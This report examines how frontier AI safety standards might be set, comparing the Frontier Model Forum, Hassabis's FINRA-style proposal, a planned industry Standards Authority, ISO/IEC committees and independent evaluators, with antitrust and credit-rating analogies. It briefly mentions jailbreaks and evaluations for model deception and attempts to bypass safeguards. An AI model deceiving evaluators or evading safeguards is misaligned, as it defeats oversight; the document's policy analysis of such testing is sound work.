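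Such an agreement is useful for safety because it stops companies from competing on speed. That restriction also makes it suspect under competition law, since customers have to wait an extra month.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Those six were still its only members when Meserole testified in June 2026, so it did not include xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer.

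The Frontier Model Forum first defined a frontier model as one that exceeded the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, that definition excluded every existing model. The Forum's *Our mission* now defines a frontier model as any general-purpose model that outperforms all those that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. A member must also have a track record of safety and clear intentions to contribute, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025).

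The Forum's three mandates are to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety, and to help companies, governments and researchers share information. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for business associations. Many such associations lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it.

Each member company has one seat on the Frontier Model Forum's board. Four of the six board members listed in the annual report held policy or external affairs posts, so the companies' technical specialists contribute mostly through the working groups. The founders also promised to set up an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds within months. In 2024 the Forum still described a global advisory board as a future plan, and its current description does not mention one. Such a board may exist, but outsiders have no visible role in governing the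 Forum.

Members' fees pay for the Forum. Its revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, far less than its members spend on a single model. It also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pool from the Forum's four founders and several philanthropic donors. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant helped the nonprofit SecureBio produce a 322-question test on practical problems in virology. The Forum says the test is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers.

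The Frontier Model Forum's information sharing is probably its best evidence that competitors can cooperate. Its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes an agreement that all the Forum's members signed in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards) by February 2026.

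A company that learns of a new jailbreak from a competitor can fix its own model before an attacker tries it, and the competitor loses little by telling. Only members of the Frontier Model Forum have been able to use the channel so far, though the Forum plans to try it with other frontier developers. But anyone may comment on the Forum's latest guidance, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, until 21 December 2026.

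Cooperation is harder when it costs a member money or delays a product. The Forum's three mandates give it no power to inspect a member's models, postpone a release or punish a company that ignores its guidance. The 2026 proposals were for a body that could do at least some of those things.

### Hassabis's proposal

The US government had already begun to intervene without settled rules. In June 2026 an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI then agreed to release GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in an Axios interview, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). A developer might reasonably prefer a demanding test it knows about in advance to an order without warning.

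In his essay of 14 July, Hassabis calls for the United States to create a standards body under federal oversight, modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers. He specifies a board that "includes" independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, while Axios describes a board with an independent majority. The difference matters because three independent directors on a board of fifteen, for example, could advise the companies but not outvote them.

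The body would set thresholds on a group of benchmarks, and any model above them would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer released the weights. Developers would share these models for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other serious dangers, along with signs of deception and attempts to bypass safeguards. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would help with national security tests.

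Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved effective and robust, a model would have to pass them before being deployed in the US market. Hassabis does not explain who would decide that the tests were good enough, so developers that disliked the requirement could keep arguing that the tests were not ready.

The body would at first develop its tests in consultation with the developers. Later it would write its own and keep them secret to prevent overfitting, in which a model does well on familiar questions but lacks the general quality they are meant to measure. Hassabis expects to revise the tests about every quarter. He also wants frontier developers to publish technical details of their models, vet key staff and maintain strong internal security.

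The essay sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum. A company could comply by sharing its model two days before release, which would leave the body little time to find anything. Review is also required only before a release, so a developer could use a dangerous model internally for months without submitting it.

The boldest suggestion is that the body could coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if the danger became serious enough. None of them can safely arrange that alone, for the same reason as in the example of the extra month of testing.

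Peers reports in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that much of the industry welcomed the proposal, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Two days after the essay appeared, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all wanted outside testing before release and a body that could limit access to dangerous models. Amodei preferred a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could itself block unsafe models.

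### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The government briefly seemed likely to take up the idea. The Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with help from industry, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 20 July 2026). But the plan stalled after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026), although his company, Meta, belongs to the Forum.

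Google, OpenAI and Anthropic carried on without the government. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that the three were working together on Hassabis's idea. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to launch a body "without government oversight" by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

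The Authority would write rules on how companies test models before release, how they report safety incidents and who may act as an outside auditor, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (金融界, 2026), an article from a Chinese financial site, reports that the Authority would also turn the companies' earlier promises into standards for practice, and that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan as a possible chief executive. Krishnan advised the White House on AI until June.

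The founders were still discussing who could join and how the Authority would divide its work with existing regulators, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*. They also had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does.

As of early December 2026, the three companies do not appear to have announced a launch, a charter or a chief executive. If the Authority opens in 2027, it will issue its rules for auditors after the companies have hired the outside evaluators they promised under the White House Accord.

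### How FINRA works

Hassabis and the three companies all took FINRA as their model, a private organisation that the brokerage industry pays for. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, which proposes an alternative to Hassabis's body. Most of FINRA's power comes from that relationship and from the law behind it.

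A 1938 law let American brokers form associations to regulate themselves if the associations registered with the SEC. Brokers didn't have to join, but members could refuse non-members the discounts that dealers gave one another. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for most brokers. The main brokers' association merged in 2007 with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms, forming FINRA as it exists today. FINRA now oversees more than 3,000 firms and has annual revenue of over $1 billion.

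Most rules that FINRA proposes need approval from the SEC, which publishes them for comment before deciding. Some routine changes take effect when FINRA files them, though the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative. FINRA's board has more members from outside the industry than from within it.

FINRA's examiners inspect firms and can demand records and testimony. If they find a serious breach, a hearing panel can fine the firm, suspend it or expel it. The firm can appeal to a council inside FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Expulsion usually ends a firm's business, because a broker must belong to FINRA to trade with the public. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling one firm, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought a private body probably could not expel a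 firm without a government agency reviewing the decision first.

The table sets FINRA beside the two plans for AI.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, according to reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Most US brokers, by law | Nobody at first; later, anyone deploying a frontier model in the US | Nobody |
| Who approves the rules | The SEC, in most cases | Unclear, but under federal oversight | The Authority itself |
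| Board | Majority from outside the industry | Includes independent experts; a majority, according to Axios | Not announced |
| Who examines companies | FINRA's own staff | The body, with federal agencies, national laboratories and outside auditors | Outside testers; perhaps the Authority too |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion from the trade | Eventually, exclusion from the US market | Not announced |
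| Outside appeal | The SEC, then the courts | Not described | Not announced |

Under current plans, the Authority would have none of FINRA's three main legal supports: compulsory membership, rules that a public agency approves, and penalties that a firm cannot escape by resigning. It would resemble FINRA mainly in being a private body that sets rules for an industry. Its members could sign contracts allowing it to fine them, but a company that objected could leave and keep selling its models.

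Expulsion might still hurt a developer if large customers, insurers or government departments refused to buy from developers outside the Authority. FINRA's predecessor attracted members in a similar way for 45 years, through the dealers' discounts. But the 1938 law permitted these discounts, and the SEC supervised the association throughout.

Hassabis's proposal is much closer to FINRA, because a company that had to pass a test before selling in the United States could not avoid it by resigning. Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law to create such a requirement. Until then, the body he proposes would depend on the same goodwill as the Authority, though a government department would be watching.

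Even with a law, an AI body would differ from FINRA because it would have far fewer members. FINRA has thousands, so it can expel one and lose little of its income from fees. If three developers paid equal shares of the Authority's budget, losing one would remove a third of it, and the staff would know this when they had to tell a developer that its model had failed.

### The "cartel" charge and antitrust law

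Some of the sharpest criticism has come from Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor. On 13 September he accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

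Cohere has a commercial interest in the argument, but the worry is reasonable. A new standard that cost every developer $5 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of revenue from a company with sales of $5 billion and 5 per cent from one with sales of $100 million. Large companies could harm their competitors unintentionally by designing a test around their own staff and computing budgets.

The news agency report of Gomez's charge includes no direct reply from the three companies. Hassabis's essay from two months earlier gives the best available answer. Under his proposal, any organisation could qualify as a frontier developer by building a good enough model, start-ups and academics with weaker models would be exempt, and open-source developers would have a voice on the board. A small company would therefore face the costs only once its models were as capable as the leaders'.

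That answers part of the objection. Exempt companies could still lose business if customers saw a frontier test as a mark of quality, and Hassabis expects the designation to carry prestige. The body would also choose the benchmarks used to decide which companies were exempt. His assurances were about the July proposal, but the Authority's founders have not yet decided who can join.

In law, a cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit competition, typically by fixing prices, dividing up customers or restricting output. The Sherman Act of 1890 makes such agreements illegal, and the most blatant ones carry per se liability, which AMTSO, the anti-malware association, tried to avoid. Courts usually treat standards more leniently, applying a "rule of reason" under which they weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition.

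Competing developers can therefore normally agree on definitions, test methods and a scale for jailbreak severity, as long as the process is fair and each company decides for itself what to sell. They can also share technical information about threats. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, but in June Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may tell one another. Agreements on prices would be illegal, and a joint refusal to supply customers who used models from a developer outside the group would be very risky.

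A company that helps write a safety standard can use it against a competitor, as happened with ASME's boiler code. In 1971 McDonnell & Miller was the leading maker of devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water ran low, and one of its executives was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee for that part of the code. He helped draft a letter asking whether a device with a time delay, a feature of a new competitor's product, met the requirements. The subcommittee's chairman, who had also helped with the letter, sent a reply implying that the device was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage customers from buying the competitor's product. In 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME liable, although the society had gained nothing from the scheme.

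Companies can also use cooperation to avoid improving safety. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American car makers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing equipment to reduce exhaust pollution. The companies had presented the arrangement as joint research on a public problem. They settled without admitting they had broken the law.

A coordinated slowdown would be the hardest agreement to defend. If three developers agreed to postpone their next models by six months, a court could treat this as an agreement to restrict output. The developers would argue that racing was dangerous, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978. A society of professional engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors could not justify such a ban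 by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

Government supervision can exempt an agreement from antitrust law. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. A body on Hassabis's plan might obtain similar protection if Congress gave an agency clear authority over a slowdown. The three companies gave up their best route to that protection when they dropped federal oversight, which made the most ambitious part of the July proposal much harder to carry out.

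A 2004 US statute that gives standards developers some antitrust protection would help less. Standards developers that notify the government of their work face the rule of reason and ordinary damages, instead of the triple damages usual in antitrust cases. But the statute protects the organisation, not the companies taking part, and a body of three competitors would struggle to meet its requirements for openness and balance. The companies could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, but the letter would not prevent Cohere or anyone else from suing.

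## The case for open consensus bodies

Cohere can influence the Standards Authority for Frontier AI only if the Authority's three founders let it. But it doesn't need a competitor's permission to offer an expert to Canada's national standards body, which belongs to the ISO/IEC committee on AI, or to object to a draft there. People who favour the formal bodies think safety standards should come from committees like this one, which let anyone affected take part and have to answer objections.

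The argument for open consensus bodies rests on their procedure, because few outsiders can judge a test of a frontier model. A hospital that buys AI services can't tell whether a developer's safety thresholds are sensible, but it may trust them more if the developer's critics and competitors had a chance to challenge them first. An auditor can then certify the developer against the standard, and customers abroad can rely on the certificate because the same standard applies there. World Trade Organization rules also encourage governments to base their technical regulations on international standards, although a government may depart from a standard that wouldn't achieve the regulation's purpose.

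### The committees and their standards

ISO and IEC set up their joint committee on AI, SC 42, in 2017. Roberts and Ziosi counted 45 countries as participating members and 25 as observers, and one of their interviewees said the AI standards process was the most diverse they had worked on. SC 42 has written dozens of documents. ISO/IEC 22989 defines terms, the 5259 series covers data quality, ISO/IEC 23894 gives advice on managing risk, and ISO/IEC 42005 explains how to assess a system's effects on people and society. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) points out that the last two contain only guidance, so companies cannot be certified against them.

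IEEE covers some of the same subjects. Its standard 7003, completed in 2024, describes processes for finding and reducing bias in an AI system. Its P3419 project will set criteria for evaluating large language models, so it deals with models more directly than most of SC 42's work does.

The main European committee is JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, created it in June 2021. Two years later the European Commission asked them for standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, to support the EU's AI Act. Companies that follow these standards will be able to show more easily that they comply with the Act. The request concerns "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, while a separate code of practice covers general-purpose models. The committees have therefore produced a good deal on managing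 AI but have not set a pass-fail threshold for any dangerous capability in a frontier model.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, is currently the standard that matters most to developers. SC 42 formed an advisory group on the idea in October 2019 and approved the project a year later, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. OpenAI released ChatGPT two years into the drafting, about a year before the standard came out.

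It has the same layout as ISO's standards for quality management and information security, so a company that already meets those can extend its existing procedures. An auditor would expect to see:

- a statement of which activities and AI systems the management system covers
- an AI policy from top management, with named people responsible for carrying it out
- an assessment of the risks, and a plan for treating them
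- an assessment of how the systems could affect individuals, groups and society
- a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls the company uses and justifies any it leaves out
- evidence that staff are competent, and records of monitoring, internal audits, management reviews and corrections

The controls come from an annex to the standard. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) counts 38 of them under nine objectives. They cover areas such as data, suppliers and each stage of a system's life. One control requires a company to document how it will verify and validate its AI systems and what criteria it will use.

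The company chooses those criteria. One developer might hold back any model that completes more than 10 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, while another sets the limit at 50 per cent. If each wrote down its limit, explained it and followed it, an auditor could certify both. A model that completed 30 per cent of the tasks would then be too dangerous for one certified company to release and acceptable to the other.

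A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year, so a developer can release several models between audits. It covers only what the company put in its scope statement. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that some certificates cover model development as well as finished products, and that the standard does not address whether staff understand the systems they manage. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that, even by the terms of the standard for certifiers, a certificate does not attest that any system is safe, lawful or fair.

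A certificate still has some value because it rules out the worst cases, in which nobody is responsible for a risk and no record exists of how the company dealt with it. After an accident, investigators would have records to start from. No one knows whether certified companies have fewer accidents. Accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025, and *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications of language models, describes the evidence on adoption as thin.

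The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could be used for the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and decided it was unsuitable. ISO's concept of risk centres on the organisation and its objectives, whereas the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. The impact assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires narrows that gap, but the Commission thought the two systems had different aims.

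CEN nevertheless approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in March 2026, without changes. Under the foreword in ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the standards bodies of 34 countries had until September to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. A company can now show the same certificate in Portugal and Turkey, though the certificate will not satisfy that part of the AI Act in Portugal.

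### Fifty interviews

Roberts and Ziosi asked whether bodies like these could cope with advanced AI. They chose 50 interviewees for their different positions: members of the formal bodies, people from rival organisations such as business consortia, and people in government and companies who use standards. This mix mattered because members of the formal bodies had an interest in the answer. One interviewee said that some of them saw everything as a nail for ISO to hammer. The interviews focused on unfair bias in large language models.

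Most interviewees thought that international standards could help and that the formal bodies had earned a good reputation with governments and industry through their procedures. But they also described four problems.

The first problem was that few companies use international AI standards, although ISO/IEC 42001 is a partial exception. Consortia and government institutes publish documents that serve much the same purpose, and people felt overwhelmed by the choice. Interviewees thought regulation or certification could increase adoption, but both have their own difficulties.

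The second problem was value-laden questions. Committees are used to settling disagreements on technical grounds, and questions of fairness are hard to settle that way. American employment guidance, for example, uses a "four-fifths rule". If an employer accepts 50 per cent of male applicants and 38 per cent of female applicants, the women's rate is 76 per cent of the men's. That is below four-fifths, so it suggests possible discrimination. One interviewee said that a standard built on this rule would be illegal to deploy in Britain, which has different equality laws. One ISO/IEC report avoids the issue by treating bias as a problem of accuracy and leaving fairness out.

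The third problem was participation. Few charities, small companies or people from poorer countries took part, because doing so takes so much time and money. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that well-paid company experts spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Delegations from poorer countries often abstained.

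The fourth problem was speed. Researchers know a fair amount about reducing bias in a system that sorts job applications, but much less about reducing it in a model that writes free text for thousands of purposes and changes every few months. Without agreement among researchers, a committee has little to reach consensus on. Wider participation can slow the work further, because newcomers sometimes reopen questions the committee had nearly settled. The bodies aim for both openness and speed, so they have to trade one against the other.

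Roberts and Ziosi do not present fairness as typical of every AI risk. Disagreement about values is probably milder for dangerous capabilities, since no government wants a model to help terrorists make a pathogen, although governments may differ on how small a chance of this is acceptable. The speed problem is probably worse for dangerous capabilities, because researchers had studied biased algorithms for years before ChatGPT, while some of the first capability evaluations date from 2023.

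### NIST's zero drafts

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, is trying to speed up standards-writing and broaden participation in it. Under its "zero drafts" project, which began in March 2025, NIST asks the public which subjects need a standard, publishes a concept paper, then writes a draft and revises it after further comments. It will submit the result to a standards body as a proposal. The body's committee can still change anything, but it starts with a nearly complete text that people outside the standards world have already read.

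NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) for the first draft even follows ISO/IEC style conventions, such as using "should" for recommendations. The draft, on what developers ought to publish about their models and datasets, appeared in July 2026, and NIST took comments until 16 September. NIST took 16 months to reach this first full draft, and an ISO project could add three years. Starting from a zero draft may shorten the ISO stage, but no zero draft has yet gone through a committee to test this.

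The second zero draft, on testing and evaluation, was still an outline at the end of July. It will help organisations plan their testing but will not focus on specific methods, so someone else will have to write the hacking tasks and set the pass mark.

Anyone can comment by email, which is much cheaper than joining a national committee. Several of the civil society interviewees doubted this would give them real influence. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit, asked NIST for clearer guidance on documenting whole systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. A system includes the tools and safeguards around a model, which can matter as much as the model itself. The July draft still covers only models and datasets.

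### Who would check the faster partners?

Roberts and Ziosi considered three ways forward. One is for newer organisations to replace the formal bodies, but companies need outside pressure to adopt safety standards, and the formal bodies already have links with governments and certifiers. Another is for the formal bodies to rely more on their fast-track procedures, but these are still slow for AI and allow less scrutiny.

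They recommend dividing the work instead. Formal bodies would standardise well-established ("trailing-edge") matters, such as management processes. Consortia and government AI safety institutes would handle "leading-edge" matters, such as the latest methods for testing models, and supply the technical specifications that the formal standards need.

This uses each side's strengths, but it leaves a gap in the argument from procedure. Suppose the Frontier Model Forum supplied the test for an ISO requirement on cyberattacks. National bodies from around the world would have approved the requirement, but six developers would have chosen the tasks and the pass mark. A certificate would carry ISO's reputation, but most of the protection would depend on a test the developers had set for themselves.

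Roberts and Ziosi do not say who should check the partners, and existing arrangements do so only in part. Accreditation bodies can assess a testing laboratory under another standard, ISO/IEC 17025, but a competent laboratory can still be running a lenient test. ISO and IEC can also put an outside organisation's specification to a vote of their members, but this would bring back much of the delay. ISO has given liaison status to MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with company and civil society members. That status lets a partner contribute to SC 42's work but gives SC 42 no say over the partner's own work.

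A committee could instead set conditions in the standard. The partner could change its tests as often as it liked if it published its reasons for the pass mark, disclosed who paid for the work and let an outside laboratory reproduce the results. The committee would review the arrangement once a year. Tests that have to stay secret could go to a reviewer bound by confidentiality. Meeting these conditions would take the partner some time, but far less than a three-year project.

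The partnership has hardly begun. Neither the Frontier Model Forum nor any government AI safety institute is on SC 42's list of liaison organisations, although their staff could join through national bodies.

### Company influence inside the committees

The most damaging objection to the consensus bodies is that large companies dominate them too. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of who sits on JTC 21, so Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other public sources. In *Bias baked in* (2025), the group reports finding 143 people: 54 from companies, 24 from consultancies, 23 from universities and think tanks, 13 from civil society and 29 others. Companies and consultancies together accounted for 55 per cent, and civil society for 9 per cent.

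The count relies on people's own descriptions of their membership, and it is incomplete. The Commission put the total at more than 200. If it was exactly 200, the search missed 57 people, and the true share for companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39 to 68 per cent.

The national committees look similar. Industry made up more than half of the French committee and civil society 4 per cent. In Britain, two of the 89 members came from civil society.

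Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, like Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees, described companies that place experts on several of these committees. One recalled meetings where people from seven countries made similar points and seemed to have reached a consensus, until it emerged that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations.

Who drafts a standard may matter more than the number of participants. An official on one national committee said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the text. JTC 21 listed editors for seven of the ISO/IEC standards it was drawing on, and six of the seven had an editor from a company. A company that already has an internal policy can offer it as a first draft, and may then spend very little to meet the final standard.

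The bodies and the Commission dispute much of this. In January 2025 the Commission accepted that industry supplied most participants, but called this a functional feature of highly technical work. By February 2026 it was citing an internal JTC 21 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half the experts.

Both counts could be right, depending on whether consultants count as industry. In Corporate Europe Observatory's figures, companies alone account for 38 per cent. If the 24 consultants called themselves independent, the non-industry share would rise from 45 to 62 per cent. But outsiders cannot settle the question, because consultants do not have to declare publicly who pays them and the survey results are on an internal platform.

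The Commission also rejected applying its own conflict-of-interest rules to JTC 21, because those rules would exclude every company that provides AI systems. CEN and CENELEC replied that they had done more than usual to inform the public, and that anyone may comment on a finished draft through a national body. The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in standards work. None of the four can vote, but the small-business organisation leads the working group responsible for the risk and quality management standards. An Oracle executive wrote that the company wanted standards to be "ethical, trustworthy, and accessible to all".

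Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) gives the outcome, dated 25 November. The Ombudsman found no maladministration and thought the Commission's review of finished standards was meaningful, but urged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open. The Commission had earlier declined to release JTC 21's minutes, citing data protection and copyright.

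One dispute in JTC 21 suggests that the procedure can work against powerful companies. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large American companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality management standard. Other experts objected that the standard was "designed before the AI Act" and did not fit. The committee agreed to go through it line by line and depart from it where necessary. This added more than a year to the work, but a consortium of developers would not have included the objectors.

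The same expert said that nobody had challenged ISO's concept of risk in SC 42 until the AI Act gave people something to compare it with. Objectors get an answer under an open procedure, but only if somebody notices the problem and has time to pursue it.

### The developers who stayed away

"Large companies" in these accounts mostly means established technology firms. Corporate Europe Observatory found Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, Google and Huawei on JTC 21, and Meta on the British committee. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that several developers of advanced AI, including OpenAI, were largely absent. These companies had no tradition of standards work and little reason to start, since their models would run without an ISO standard.

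There is little public sign that this has changed. Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, but a company can be certified without helping to write the standard. OpenAI or Anthropic may have sent experts to national committees since the interviews, but this is hard to check without public membership lists. Their most visible effort in 2026 has been the Authority they are planning with Google. If they stay out of the formal committees, the experts there will have to write standards for frontier models without the people who train some of the most capable ones.

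## The case for independent and public researchers

A standards committee without members from OpenAI or Anthropic could still get help from people who have tested those companies' models. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR have done this work since 2023, and the American and British governments employ their own specialists. Some researchers and former officials want such people to take the lead, arguing that nobody who decides what "safe" and "tested" mean should take money from the companies being tested.

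A safety standard contains many judgements, such as how many attempts a model gets at a task. A paid expert can settle each doubtful point in a client's favour without being dishonest or writing anything false.

Economists have studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment in which some factories were instead assigned an auditor at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and a second team rechecked some of their readings. The randomly assigned auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of payment. It also depended on a fixed legal limit and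 an instrument that could measure pollution, and frontier AI has few comparable limits or instruments.

### The Council on Foreign Relations proposal

In July 2026, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy published a detailed plan along these lines at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, in response to Hassabis's proposal. Nguyen was formerly chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST, and Duffy directs the council's AI programme. They think that a body modelled on FINRA could work, but that its success depends on details Hassabis left open.

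Their first step is to split the work into three parts, with separate organisations and separate money:

- Specifications, which define "safe" and "tested". Only neutral, non-industry money would pay for these.
- Infrastructure, meaning the testing equipment that all evaluators share. Developers would pay for it through an engineering body such as MLCommons.
- Evaluation, which institutions with a record of public-interest work would carry out. One suggestion pairs RAND, a research institute with long experience of classified work, with the Center for Democracy & Technology.

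For a test of whether a model can break into a company's network, the specification would list the tasks and set the highest acceptable score. The infrastructure would include a simulated network and a harness, the software that lets the model run commands. Developers would pay for both but have no say in what score is acceptable.

They could still influence the result through the test equipment. If the test harness stopped every attempt after an hour, a model that needed three hours to break in would score zero. Someone independent would have to approve the equipment as well as the pass mark.

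In the second step of the plan, a developer would promise several years of funding and evaluator access in a single agreement, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either. The access would include models that the company uses internally but has not released. Developers now give evaluators access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements.

The third step is to decide how to handle secret information before any arises. A small group with security clearances would use government intelligence to improve the tests, but the government would not write the tests. The public would see ratings, the developer would see confidential findings about its own model, and only cleared officials would see the details of a dangerous capability.

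The remaining steps are less specific. Nguyen and colleagues want evaluation to become a profession, with scholarships, stable careers and rules on conflicts of interest. They want the body to certify companies' processes and continuous monitoring rather than individual models, partly because the science of measurement is immature. Allied governments and public-interest groups would have reserved seats, and funding to assess effects on privacy and other rights would be protected.

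The plan's weakest point is its reliance on neutral funding. Nguyen and colleagues don't name a source for it, and philanthropy may not be neutral enough. Jaan Tallinn, a large donor to AI safety research, also led an early investment round in Anthropic. Governments are the obvious alternative, but they would bring their own political interests. The plan also doesn't say who would pay the evaluators' salaries. If the developers' multiyear commitments covered them, the companies would still be paying for the evaluations.

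### The comparison with credit-rating agencies

Nguyen and colleagues compare developers that fund their own evaluators to bond issuers that pay for their own credit ratings. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Until about 1970, investors paid the agencies through subscriptions to their publications. The agencies then began charging the issuers, who wanted high ratings so they could borrow cheaply.

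In the 2000s, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. The official US inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of those it had rated triple-A in 2006.

Outside AI auditors most resemble rating agencies in that their customers can choose among them. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the one that offered the best rating. Under the White House Accord, each developer picks its own outside auditor and could replace one whose findings it disliked.

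METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although developers give it free access to their models. A developer therefore couldn't put pressure on METR by withholding a fee, but it could do so by withdrawing that access.

Accenture, a large consulting firm, is closer to a rating agency because Anthropic pays it directly for evaluation work, according to a Japanese news article, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Anthropic wants a pooled fund or government money to pay for such work eventually, but neither exists yet. Under its own criteria, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an evaluator shouldn't depend financially on the company it evaluates. Accenture could easily survive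 losing the contract, though the staff who work on it might lose their jobs.

Regulation also made credit ratings more valuable than AI evaluations are today. Banks and investment funds had to hold securities with good ratings, so issuers badly needed them. A developer can sell a model in the United States without passing any outside test, so it has less to gain from a lenient one. That would change if developers had to pass a test before selling a model, as Hassabis proposes for a later stage.

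The credit rating agencies' statistical models also underestimated how many home loans would fail together if house prices fell across the country, and neutral funding alone would not have corrected that mistake. The mistake became visible within a few years, when borrowers stopped paying. An evaluator that underestimates the risk of a catastrophe could keep its reputation for much longer, because a catastrophe might be unlikely in any one year even if the risk were far too high.

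### The American and British institutes

Government institutes don't need fees from developers. The US Commerce Department announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to new models before and after release.

The department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and changed its mandate. CAISI became the industry's main contact in the federal government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign AI systems and represents American interests in international standards work, including by opposing foreign rules the administration considers burdensome.

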